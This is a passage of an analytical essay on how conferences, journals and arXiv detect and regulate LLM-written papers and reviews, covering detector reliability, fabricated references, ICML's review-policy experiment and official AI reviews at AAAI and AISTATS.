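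The chairs' best protection against such errors is the requirement that Pangram flag most of a paper's windows. A 5,000-word paper has about 50 windows of 100 words, so Pangram must flag about 40 of them for the paper to reach 80%. That would almost never happen to an innocent author if errors were independent. But an author tends to write in the same style throughout, or use the same editing tool on every page, so a mistake about one window makes mistakes about the others more likely.

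The same problem undermines the rule about authors with more than one paper. The chairs rejected papers scoring between 80% and 90% without a normal appeal if an author had another desk-rejected submission. If an author's permitted editing triggers the detector, a second high score repeats the first mistake and is not further evidence of a violation. It also removes the author's chance to explain the first mistake.

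### Which LLM the author used

Two authors who break the same rule in the same way can also face very different risks of being caught by a detector. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 LLMs each reduce *PNAS* abstracts to their key points and write them up again. They submitted 400 abstracts from each LLM to Pangram 3.3.2. It labelled 6.5% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5 as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. It also missed 45% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences, compared with 27% in the social sciences. These gaps might be smaller at a conference, because full papers give a detector more text to analyse than abstracts do.

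Nakajima and Mizuno found a trade-off in the obvious remedy, training the detector on more LLMs. They built 23 detectors, one for each LLM, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. When they flagged every abstract that at least one detector had flagged, they caught nearly all the AI text but also 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 LLMs flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of the abstracts written by Muse-Glimmer.

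Checking the result with a second detector takes fewer resources. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them as human-written. At least one detector was wrong about each of those 108 articles. A venue that acted only when both detectors flagged a paper would accuse fewer innocent people but miss more AI-written papers. Authors can also disguise AI text, so a low score doesn't prove that a person wrote the paper.

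A score is also hard to recheck later. Nakajima and Mizuno note that Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so an author rejected in June can no longer repeat the test that the chairs relied on. A newer version's result wouldn't settle whether the original result was reasonable.

### Who should have to prove what

The chairs anticipated some of these objections. They accept that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as authors who break the rule, but argue that the research community shouldn't be responsible for telling them apart. They think anyone who uses AI extensively should keep records. They also call their thresholds conservative and say they used every available measure to separate the two groups.

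Venues can reasonably ask someone who had an LLM write most of a paper to document the process, but they rely on a detector to identify these people. An author who did nothing beyond permitted editing had no reason to expect a demand for proof, and authors in the top band had no chance to provide any. For instance, if a researcher wrote a complete paper in French and had an LLM translate it, the translation might score above 90%. The chairs class translation as borderline, and she could have settled the matter by sending them the French text.

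Even the maker of the detector recommends more caution. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* compares its product to a metal detector, whose alarm is a reason to look further, not to arrest someone. That advice is for teachers, who can talk to a student and look at the document's revision history. A conference has less time, but the chairs could have allowed every author to appeal and still saved reviewers most of the time these papers would have taken. At 20 minutes per appeal, judging all 301 papers would have taken about 100 hours, or 20 hours for each of the five people who signed the post. Reviewing them would have taken about 1,800 hours, at three reviews per paper and two hours per review.

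The critic Freddie deBoer doubts that people should rely on Pangram's percentages at all. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* describes dozens of trials in which he mixed human and LLM writing and always got a verdict of either 100% human or 100% AI. The position track's scores were not all or nothing, perhaps because a conference paper has many more windows than the texts he tried. But his trials are a good reason to read a score as a count of suspicious passages, not as the proportion of words an LLM wrote.

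### Evidence in the paper itself

In 2026, ICLR used text detectors only to choose which submissions area chairs should examine more closely. In its response to complaints about AI-generated papers, it promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found "concrete evidence", such as a false claim or a fabricated reference, citing the risk of false positives.

This standard protects honest authors, but it makes part of ICLR's policy almost impossible to enforce. In the same response, ICLR said it would desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed LLM use. If such a paper's claims and references are accurate, it contains no concrete evidence of this kind.

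Fabricated references do leave such evidence. At ICLR, area chairs checked the references flagged by the screening software described earlier, and the program chairs then checked them all again. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let the authors appeal. It doesn't say how many papers it rejected for this reason, only that they help explain why it desk-rejected more papers than usual that year.

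A confirmed fabricated citation is far stronger evidence than a detector score, because an accused author can rebut the charge by producing the cited paper, and an outsider can repeat the search years later.

Checking by hand is slow, however. If the software flagged one in ten of 60,000 papers and three people looked at each, they would have to make 18,000 checks. ICLR could reduce this number by running the software when authors upload their papers and letting them correct or explain the flagged references. That would spare authors who had cited translated titles, but it would also let careless authors fix their errors, which would remove the evidence that they had been careless. This is probably a good trade for a venue that mainly wants accurate papers.

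Venues can't rely on reviewers to notice fabrications. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, writes that an independent analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, which makes software for checking references, did the analysis. Reviewers had been told to flag hallucinations that year, according to the NeurIPS board's reply, quoted in Fortune (2026).

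The board also argued that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. This defence is fair for a garbled title or a wrong list of authors, but weaker when the cited paper doesn't exist and the citing paper's argument depends on its supposed findings.

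Hullman asks whether NeurIPS should retract papers with false references or let the authors correct them. The answer could reasonably depend on when someone notices the error. Rejecting a paper before review saves reviewers' time and gives authors a strong reason to check their references. After acceptance, reviewers have already judged the research worthwhile, so retracting the paper over one bad reference in the introduction seems excessive. A false reference that supports a central claim is much more serious, because it casts doubt on a result that readers may already be using.

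### arXiv's ban

The preprint server arXiv has no panel to catch mistakes, and it punishes carelessness more severely than the conferences do. TechSpot (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a member of arXiv's moderation team, announced in May that authors who submit LLM output without checking it will be banned for a year. After that, they must get work published at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can post on arXiv again, so they may be kept off the server for much longer than a year.

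ArXiv moderators need clear evidence in the paper, such as a leftover chatbot line offering to make changes, and must verify it before imposing a penalty. Authors can appeal. ArXiv reasons that authors who missed something so obvious probably didn't check the rest, so readers can't trust the paper as a whole. This is plausible, though one careless co-author could have pasted in the line after the others had checked everything. ArXiv holds each author responsible for all the contents.

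A single offence is enough for a ban. This is easier to defend when the evidence is a sentence that any reader can see and no author could have meant to publish than when it is a detector score. Detector scores are so uncertain for edited text that a ban based on them would be much too harsh.

### What a careful author leaves behind

ICLR's search and arXiv's rule both miss a machine-written paper that somebody has checked. The researcher in the first test case had an LLM write up her own experiments and then read every sentence herself, so her paper contains no false references or chatbot notes. ArXiv allows her paper. The position track would reject it, but could prove a breach only with a detector or her drafts.

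A dishonest author can also pass these checks, since looking up 40 references takes an hour or two and an LLM with web access can do much of it. The Decoder points out that finding errors of content takes much more work than finding invented sources, because even clearly AI-generated text can be factually correct, so someone would have to check each fact. Fabricated references will therefore probably become a less useful warning sign as AI systems improve, even if the papers contain just as many other mistakes.

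The journal TMLR has tried questioning authors about their papers. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes an informal trial by Nihar Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, who picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected in August and invited their authors to talk to him first. One paper's author withdrew it, another was too busy, and a third missed the appointment. Shah spoke to the other seven papers' authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. He asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant, and detailed ones about the theory and the design of the experiments. Three papers' authors couldn't answer even the basic questions. All ten papers ended in rejection.

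These papers were already heading for rejection, so the trial can't show how many authors at TMLR would fail such a test. It also had no comparison group of authors known to have written their own papers, some of whom might do badly because they were nervous or speaking in a second language. Passing the test doesn't establish who wrote the prose, since an author who had an LLM write the whole paper could study it carefully and pass. That may still be the right result for a journal that wants someone to answer for the paper. The test's main drawback is the time it takes, so it makes more sense for a few dozen suspicious papers than for every submission.

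Journals can also decline to investigate. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, reports that three reputable journals asked him within two months to review papers that he considered largely or substantially AI-generated. All three required authors to disclose AI use, and he found each disclosure missing or incomplete. The editors told him they would take no action, though he could raise his concern in a critical review. His judgement that an LLM wrote the papers is no easier to verify than a detector's. An editor can reject a paper for being bad, as his title suggests, without settling whether an LLM wrote it, but somebody still has to read the paper closely enough to explain what is wrong with it.

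## Reviewers who use AI: rules, compliance and effects

Many reviewers also use an LLM to do their close reading. Conferences have tried banning this, allowing some of it, and asking reviewers to disclose it. In 2026, ICML used both a ban and a more permissive rule and compared the results.

### Understanding, polishing and judging

ICML's permissive policy allowed reviewers to ask an LLM to explain an unfamiliar term in a paper or tidy the English of a finished review, but not to ask it whether the paper was good.

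In the sample workflow in ICML's policy, the reviewer reads the paper herself and asks the LLM about the mathematics and related work as she goes. Without using the LLM, she then writes a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, her overall judgement with three main reasons, and her questions for the authors. She can then use the LLM to polish her text. She may not ask it for a summary, because ICML wants people to assess the papers and considers summarising part of that.

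These uses are hard to keep apart. A reviewer who asks an LLM why one lemma follows from another is trying to understand the paper, but if the reply is that it doesn't follow, she has a reason for rejection that she didn't find herself. The policy also allows her to ask about overlaps with earlier work, and a list of overlaps is most of the argument for calling a paper unoriginal. The policy doesn't specify whether the LLM may check a proof or turn her bullet points into paragraphs.

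### Why conferences set limits

The most common reason for restricting reviewers' use of AI is confidentiality. Authors hand over unpublished work on trust, and a reviewer who pastes it into a commercial chatbot gives a copy to a company that may store it or train on it. Under ICML's permissive policy, reviewers may use only tools that don't train on logged data and that limit how long they keep it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues admit in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025) that they can't realistically enforce this. Confidentiality is a weaker argument at ICLR, where anyone can download the anonymous submissions while they are under review. The argument also wouldn't apply to an LLM that the conference ran itself.

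ICML and ICLR also hold reviewers responsible for false claims and invented references, whatever tool produced them, but it is much harder to hold anyone responsible for a lazy opinion. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports an argument by the economist Alex Imas that judging the quality of an AI review takes as much work as reviewing the paper. If he is right, a reviewer who does less work than that has not really checked the LLM's verdict, even if she says she has.

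Extra reviewers add little unless they are independent. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviews at ICLR 2026 resembled one another more than human reviews did. The difference was modest in the parts on weaknesses and questions, at about a third of a standard deviation. Similar criticisms aren't necessarily wrong, but an area chair who looks for consensus will count one opinion three times if three reviewers copy the same LLM.

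These arguments don't depend on AI reviews being bad. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews are better than those by well-paid experts. But a conference that wants an LLM's opinion can ask for it openly, without reviewers passing it off as their own.

NeurIPS also warns that authors may adjust their text so that an LLM will rate it highly, and that a reviewer who relies on an LLM could unfairly penalise authors "who wrote their papers for people and not for machines".

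Conferences weigh these reasons differently. The table draws partly on a survey of reviewing policies in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

| Venue | What reviewers may use an LLM for |
|---|---|
| CVPR 2026 | Nothing |
| NeurIPS 2026, datasets track | Nothing |
| ACM conferences such as CHI | Improving the language of a review, without showing the LLM any of the paper |
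| *Nature* | Improving the language, with no paper content in public or unsecured tools |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Understanding the paper and related work, and polishing the review |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Only the conference's own LLM, and only on papers where NeurIPS allows it |
| ICLR 2026 | No task ruled out by name, but reviewers must disclose all use, answer for the result and protect confidentiality |

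### How many ICLR reviews an LLM wrote

In November 2025, ICLR 2026 authors began to complain about their reviews. One said a reviewer had asked 40 AI-generated questions. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty for a proper count of AI-generated reviews, and Pangram accepted the offer.

According to Emi, Pangram ran every review through EditLens, a detector that estimates how heavily an LLM has edited a text and sorts it into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. EditLens classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a control, Pangram tested the reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. EditLens labelled none as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited. Pangram sells detectors and benefits from an alarming number, but the control makes it unlikely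 that many of the 15,899 reviews were written entirely by humans.

But like other tests on text from before ChatGPT, the control can't measure how the detector classifies human writing polished by an LLM, which ICLR allowed. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared EditLens with a rival method on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

| Category | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
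| Written by a person and refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

Both methods indicate that LLMs had a part in more than half of the reviews, but their estimates of the share written entirely by LLMs are 24% and 5%. Across ICLR's 76,139 reviews, that would be about 18,300 and 3,800 reviews. The true share is unknown, and *Sem-Detect* doesn't claim to establish it.

Authors' complaints give some support to Pangram's labels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* searched 159,775 author comments and found 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human. But authors probably complained about the most blatant cases, and some may have first looked up Pangram's labels, which the company had put online.

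Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an average score of about 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 for human-written ones. Emi also argues that the averages would be the same if reviewers had only used AI to polish their own opinions, so they must have let it judge the papers too. That may be true, but the gap could also arise because reviewers who rely on an LLM are more lenient or less expert to begin with.

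The exact share of AI-generated reviews is uncertain, but it has probably been growing for years. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a separate detector on ICLR reviews from 2021 and found that the share of reviews the detector classified as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025. The detector made no mistakes on its training reviews, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

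### What ICLR did about it

ICLR responded the day after Pangram published its count. It warned that reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions rejected. It asked authors who had received such reviews to send the evidence privately to their area chairs.

In the main check that followed, which was milder, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs could consider this when reporting low-quality reviews, much as they would if a review was far too short. ICLR chose not to penalise reviewers who had used an LLM to improve their writing if their judgements were reasonable. Reviewers who are repeatedly reported for low quality will lose their place in the pool.

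This approach is fair to reviewers, since two detectors must flag a review and a person must confirm the problem before anyone is penalized. But an area chair can easily let through a fluent, plausible review by someone who never opened the paper. ICLR doesn't say how many reviews both detectors flagged or how many reviewers it removed, so it's hard to judge how well the system worked.

### ICML's two policies

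ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Some senior researchers told the organisers of the next conference that bans were unrealistic, while others stressed the damage done when reviewers delegate their reviews to LLMs. The organisers therefore surveyed past reviewers in November 2025. In the second of two surveys, 74 of 500 people replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive policy. As authors, about half would have required a ban for their own papers.

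ICML offered both a conservative policy, which banned LLMs except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers, and a permissive one, which allowed help with understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers allowed polishing because about 40% of respondents said that doing without writing help would hamper them. They knew this would make enforcement harder, because a detector can't prove a breach if reviewers are allowed to have an LLM reword their text.

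Authors could require the ban on LLMs for their paper or accept either policy. If they required the ban, any of them who also served as reviewers had to be willing to follow it, so that people couldn't prohibit LLMs in reviews of their own papers while using LLMs to review other people's. Each reviewer followed a single policy for all their assigned papers.

Support for a ban was much lower when people made the actual choice than in the survey. According to Kim and colleagues, authors required the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% accepted either. Sampling error in a survey of 74 people could explain a gap of about 11 percentage points between the survey and the authors' actual choices, but not the gap of 20. The people who replied to the survey probably favored a ban more than most people do. ICML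 still placed 63% of its reviewers under the ban, because it put most of those who accepted either policy there.

### 795 reviews and 497 papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) reported that hidden marks in the PDFs had revealed LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use LLMs. This method gave the organisers far better evidence than a text detector could have. A person checked every case, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

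ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews broke the rules. Of the 506 reviewers, 108 had no paper that depended on their conduct. The other 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them, about 2% of all submissions.

ICML probably caught only a small share of the reviewers who broke the ban. The 506 it caught were about 4.5% of the reviewers under the ban. In a later survey that excluded them, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM. If those respondents were typical, about 26% of reviewers under the ban broke it, and ICML caught roughly one in six of them. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may find only the most careless cases.

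### Should coauthors pay for a reviewer's breach?

ICML's rejection of the 497 papers also punished coauthors who had done nothing wrong. The conference's overall acceptance rate was 26.6%, so if these papers were of average quality, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted.

The case for penalizing a paper when its nominated reviewer breaks the rules is that each submission needs about four reviews and is expected to supply a reviewer in return. A nominee who breaks the rules hasn't met that obligation. Reviewers may also care more about harm to a paper they wrote with friends and students than about a reprimand.

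But the coauthors had no good way to prevent the breach. Reviewing is confidential, so they weren't supposed to look at a colleague's reviews. ICML also showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so a student, for example, couldn't see whether her supervisor was working under the ban.

NeurIPS also makes coauthors share some penalties, but gives them a better chance to act. Soon after the deadline, it tells all authors of a paper which of them are reviewers. If one of those reviewers is late, none of the authors can see their paper's reviews until the late reviews arrive or the response period is nearly over. Coauthors can ask a colleague whether the reviews are in and keep reminding them until they are. NeurIPS keeps desk rejection as a last resort for gross negligence.

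A fairer penalty for secret LLM use would be to bar the reviewer from submitting for a year or more and let the coauthors nominate a replacement reviewer. Some respondents to ICML's survey suggested bans lasting several years. Such a ban could also disrupt collaborations, but future coauthors would know about it before they wrote a paper with the reviewer. If the reviewer is the only author, rejecting the paper harms nobody else.

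In Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), the machine learning researcher Ben Recht calls ICML's enforcement a farce built on badly designed surveys, at a conference too large for its decisions to mean much. He predicts that reviewers will check for marks next time, and argues that more rules make reviewing more mechanical and so better suited to LLMs. Recht is right that 74 replies are a weak basis for a policy, and his prediction about reviewers may well be right too. But ICML put nobody who had asked for the permissive policy under the ban, so the 506 reviewers could easily have declined to make the promise they broke.

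### The randomised experiment

Kim and colleagues report an experiment that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of ICML's two policies, without overriding anyone's stated requirements. This was a better test than comparing AI reviews with human ones after the fact.

In one part of the experiment, the organisers took the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors had agreed to either policy and switched a random 10% of them to the ban.

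| Average outcome | Switched to the ban (1,686 papers) | Left under the permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The other part randomised reviewers who had agreed to either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLMs, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. The researchers compared reviews of 940 papers that had at least one review from each group. Reviewers under the permissive policy scored the same paper 0.002 points higher on average, a negligible difference. Confidence was also the same in both groups.

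The clearest difference was that reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher in the comparison of papers but no higher in the comparison of reviewers. Adjusting for length removed about half of the small gain. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS had found that people rate a review more highly when it is padded with useless text, so the permissive policy may have made reviews longer without making them better.

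### What the near-zero effects can't show

Both policies forbade reviewers to let an LLM judge the paper. Even with perfect compliance, the experiment would only have tested whether using an LLM to help understand papers and polish reviews changes the scores. It wasn't designed to test what happens when an LLM writes the whole review.

Compliance was also poor, which made the two groups more similar. Suppose the permissive policy leads an extra fraction *c* of reviewers to use an LLM, using one changes a reviewer's score by *d* points on average, and the policy affects scores in no other way. The groups' average scores will then differ by only *c* × *d* points, so even a large effect of LLM use will look small if few reviewers change their behaviour.

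In the comparison of reviewers, the true difference in scores could be as large as about 0.07 points in either direction. Dividing 0.07 by *c* gives the largest average effect of LLM use consistent with the data. There are two rough ways to estimate *c*.

| Evidence of LLM use | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy | *c* | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who admitted it in the survey | 22.5% | 91.5% | 0.69 | 0.10 |
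| Reviews that Pangram didn't label as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | 0.13 | 0.55 |

An effect of 0.10 points would hardly matter, but 0.55 points from each reviewer could easily decide a borderline paper. Neither estimate of *c* is very good, because the survey relies on people's honesty and wasn't limited to the randomised reviewers, and Pangram can't detect when someone used an LLM only to understand a paper. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that allowing limited help doesn't distort scores, but much weaker evidence about LLM-written text.

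Another weakness in the comparison of papers is that those under the permissive policy could also get reviewers who were under the ban. Judging by the total number of reviews, only about 60% of their reviews came from people who were allowed to use an LLM.

The overall average score also can't show whether reviewers have started to make the same mistakes. If they had, the average scores of individual papers should have been more spread out under the permissive policy, because shared errors don't cancel. Their standard deviation was slightly smaller under the permissive policy (0.72) than under the ban (0.74). That is mildly reassuring, though the same problems with compliance apply.

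### What reviewers admitted

The anonymous survey ran for two weeks in July and received 1,486 responses, from about 7% of the people who had reviewed papers or overseen reviews. Among reviewers under the ban, 165 of 732 (22.5%) said they had used an LLM. Among those under the permissive policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) admitted at least one forbidden use. For example, 24.2% said they had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses.

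The true figures are probably higher. The survey excluded people already caught, and winners of ICML's top award for reviewers were overrepresented, although reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results. Another 9.7% of reviewers weren't sure which policy they had been under. In a sample of reviews submitted under the ban, Pangram labelled only about half as human-written. Grammar checkers, which the ban allowed, may explain some of the rest but are unlikely to explain them all.

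Reviewers who acknowledged doubtful uses often blamed their workload, a lack of time or unclear rules. The rules were unclear in places. For example, the permissive policy didn't mention using an LLM to check technical correctness, which 40.7% of reviewers under that policy had done. One respondent admitted that an LLM may sometimes have influenced them "to change the final judgment".

About 76% of reviewers who used an LLM said it saved them time, and a similar share said it improved their reviews, but 12.5% said it took them extra time. These are the reviewers' own impressions, and area chairs' ratings don't show much improvement.

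ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs, and 75 of the 160 who responded had used one. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked an LLM to synthesise the reviewers' views. Area chairs' use of LLMs deserves at least as much attention as reviewers' use, because an LLM that misses a correct objection raised by only one reviewer when summarising the reviews can affect the decision on the paper.

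Respondents disagreed about what to do with a rule that organisers can't enforce. Some wanted a total ban, since any permitted use would tempt people to go further. Others thought restrictions mainly punish honest reviewers, and preferred to judge reviews by their quality. Kim and colleagues lean towards clearer guidance, a form on which reviewers can describe their LLM use without stigma, and smaller workloads. Smaller workloads would address the reason many reviewers gave for breaking the rules, but they are the hardest of the three to provide.

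### NeurIPS supplies its own LLM

Many respondents wanted conferences to provide an approved LLM, and NeurIPS tried this in 2026. Main-track reviewers could use only the LLM built into the reviewing website, and only on certain papers. The datasets track kept a complete ban, and reviewers of position papers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

NeurIPS set up an experiment in which reviewers work without an LLM, with an LLM and very little guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. It assigns the condition at random for each paper, so the same person may review one paper without an LLM and another with one. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under. NeurIPS had planned to include every reviewer, according to its handbook, but according to the experiment's page, it includes only reviewers who volunteer and papers whose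 authors agree.

This design should answer some questions that ICML's could not. Comparing a reviewer's assisted and unassisted work controls for many of the differences between people who like LLMs and people who don't. NeurIPS also records reviewers' full conversations with the LLM, with names replaced by random codes, so researchers can see whether a reviewer asked for a definition or a verdict without relying on memory or a text detector. Comparing the two kinds of guidance may show whether better instructions stop reviewers from delegating their judgement.

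NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results yet. The results may not apply to reviewers who refused to take part, and area chairs may again rate longer reviews higher. The logs also won't record what reviewers do in another browser window. If participants in the unassisted condition behave like ICML's reviewers under the ban, more than a fifth of them will have used an LLM anyway.

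## AI reviews as an official part of the panel

A conference can also run an LLM itself, instead of giving one to reviewers and relying on them to follow the rules. The organisers then know which review an LLM wrote and where the paper's text went. How much the AI review can influence a decision depends on who reads it and when.

| Design | Example | Who sees the AI review | Can it affect the decision? |
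|---|---|---|---|
| Private feedback before submission | Paper Assistant Tool at ICLR 2027 | The authors | Only if the authors change the paper |
| Labelled review beside the human ones | AAAI-26 | Authors, reviewers and chairs | Yes, although it has no score or recommendation |
| Labelled review beside the human ones | AISTATS 2027 | Authors first, then reviewers and area chairs | Yes, through the discussion |
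| AI reviews in place of human ones | First round of Agents4Science | Organisers, and later the public | Yes, low scores alone could reject a paper |

ICLR 2025 tried a neighbouring idea, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied. Its tool gave reviewers suggestions about reviews they had already written.

### Feedback that only authors see

Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on Gemini models, started as a pilot at STOC and moved on to ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR 2027. ICLR authors could use it from 11 to 18 September. Each author had one voucher, each paper could go through the tool once, and feedback usually arrived within 12 hours. ICLR promised that Google would not train on the papers. The main aim was to give all authors the same access to a capable model.

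85% of STOC participants also said the feedback had made their paper clearer. At NeurIPS, 54.4% of respondents reported "an improvement in performance", which ICLR doesn't explain. ICLR reports no comparison group for any of these figures, and authors who found the feedback useless may not have replied. A conference could get much better evidence by giving vouchers to a random half of the authors who wanted one and comparing the two groups' review scores, though the other half would miss out.

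ICLR warns that the tool may flag correct statements as errors and miss real flaws. These mistakes do little harm in private feedback, because an author who understands her proof can ignore a wrong objection to it. In an official review, an area chair could count the same objection against her paper.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI took that risk when it reviewed papers for its 2026 conference, between August and November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI reviews were produced. An LLM, which Verma identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5, went through each paper in five stages, looking for problems with its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations and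 search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems such as reviews that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected the serious cases.

The system finished all the reviews in less than a day. They cost less than $1 per paper and less than $23,000 in total, and OpenAI donated the usage.

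The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers, but senior committee members could use them when deciding which papers to send to the second phase.

A voluntary survey drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. But they also scored higher for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for containing technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

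Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

Everyone knew which review came from the LLM, so enthusiasm or distrust could have affected the ratings. Authors rated the AI review more favourably than reviewers and chairs did, possibly because it gave no recommendation and so gave disappointed authors less cause for resentment than a human review recommending rejection.

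The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Other complaints were that the reviews nitpicked, ran too long, misread equations and tables, and showed a shallow grasp of the paper's field.

Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on opinions. They had an LLM plant 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference, then counted how many the reviews identified.

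| Type of planted error | LLM with a single prompt | Full AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The multi-stage system clearly beats a single prompt, and its weakness on significance matches the complaints. The results don't show whether it beats a human reviewer, because it was compared with another LLM setup. An LLM may also be better at spotting the kind of error an LLM would plant. The test counts the errors found but doesn't penalise false alarms, which favours a system that produces long lists.

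It is also unclear how much the reviews changed decisions. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, but people are poor judges of what influenced them. Every paper got an AI review, so there were no papers without one for comparison.

### AISTATS holds its AI review back

According to its *Call for Papers* for 2027, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS) gives every submission an AI review that concentrates on factual correctness. Human reviewers can't see it while they write their own reviews. Authors were scheduled to receive it with the human reviews on 16 November so that they could reply to it. Reviewers and area chairs could then use it in a discussion that was due to end on 3 December. Decisions are due on 20 January.

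This design is better than AAAI's in two ways. The LLM doesn't assess significance, where AAAI's system did worst. The area chair also gets human opinions that the AI review hasn't influenced, if reviewers follow the rules. This matters because reviewers' errors average out only if they are independent. AISTATS will be able to see which reviewers changed their scores after the AI review appeared.

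Area chairs tend to ignore an objection that only one reviewer raises, even if it is correct, so an AI review that confirms it could help when only one person has checked the proof. But a tired reviewer may repeat the LLM's objection without checking it, which makes a single mistake look like two people's opinion. Reviewers also take a considerable risk if they skip the proof because the LLM found nothing wrong, since AAAI's system missed about a quarter of the planted correctness errors.

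### King and Worthington's comparison

AAAI and AISTATS added AI reviews to human ones. The strongest evidence for going further comes from King and Worthington, who compared AI reviews with the best human reviews they could find. Their sample included 124 papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026, from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays outside experts well to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

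Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper both with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and with a specially written prompt and web search. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, chosen so that the judge came from a different developer from the reviewer. It ranked each pair of reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, communication and sources.

In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 compared each pair of AI and human reviews in both orders, and that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. The overall rankings used only the reviews, but when GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

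Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that an LLM had written one review in each. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

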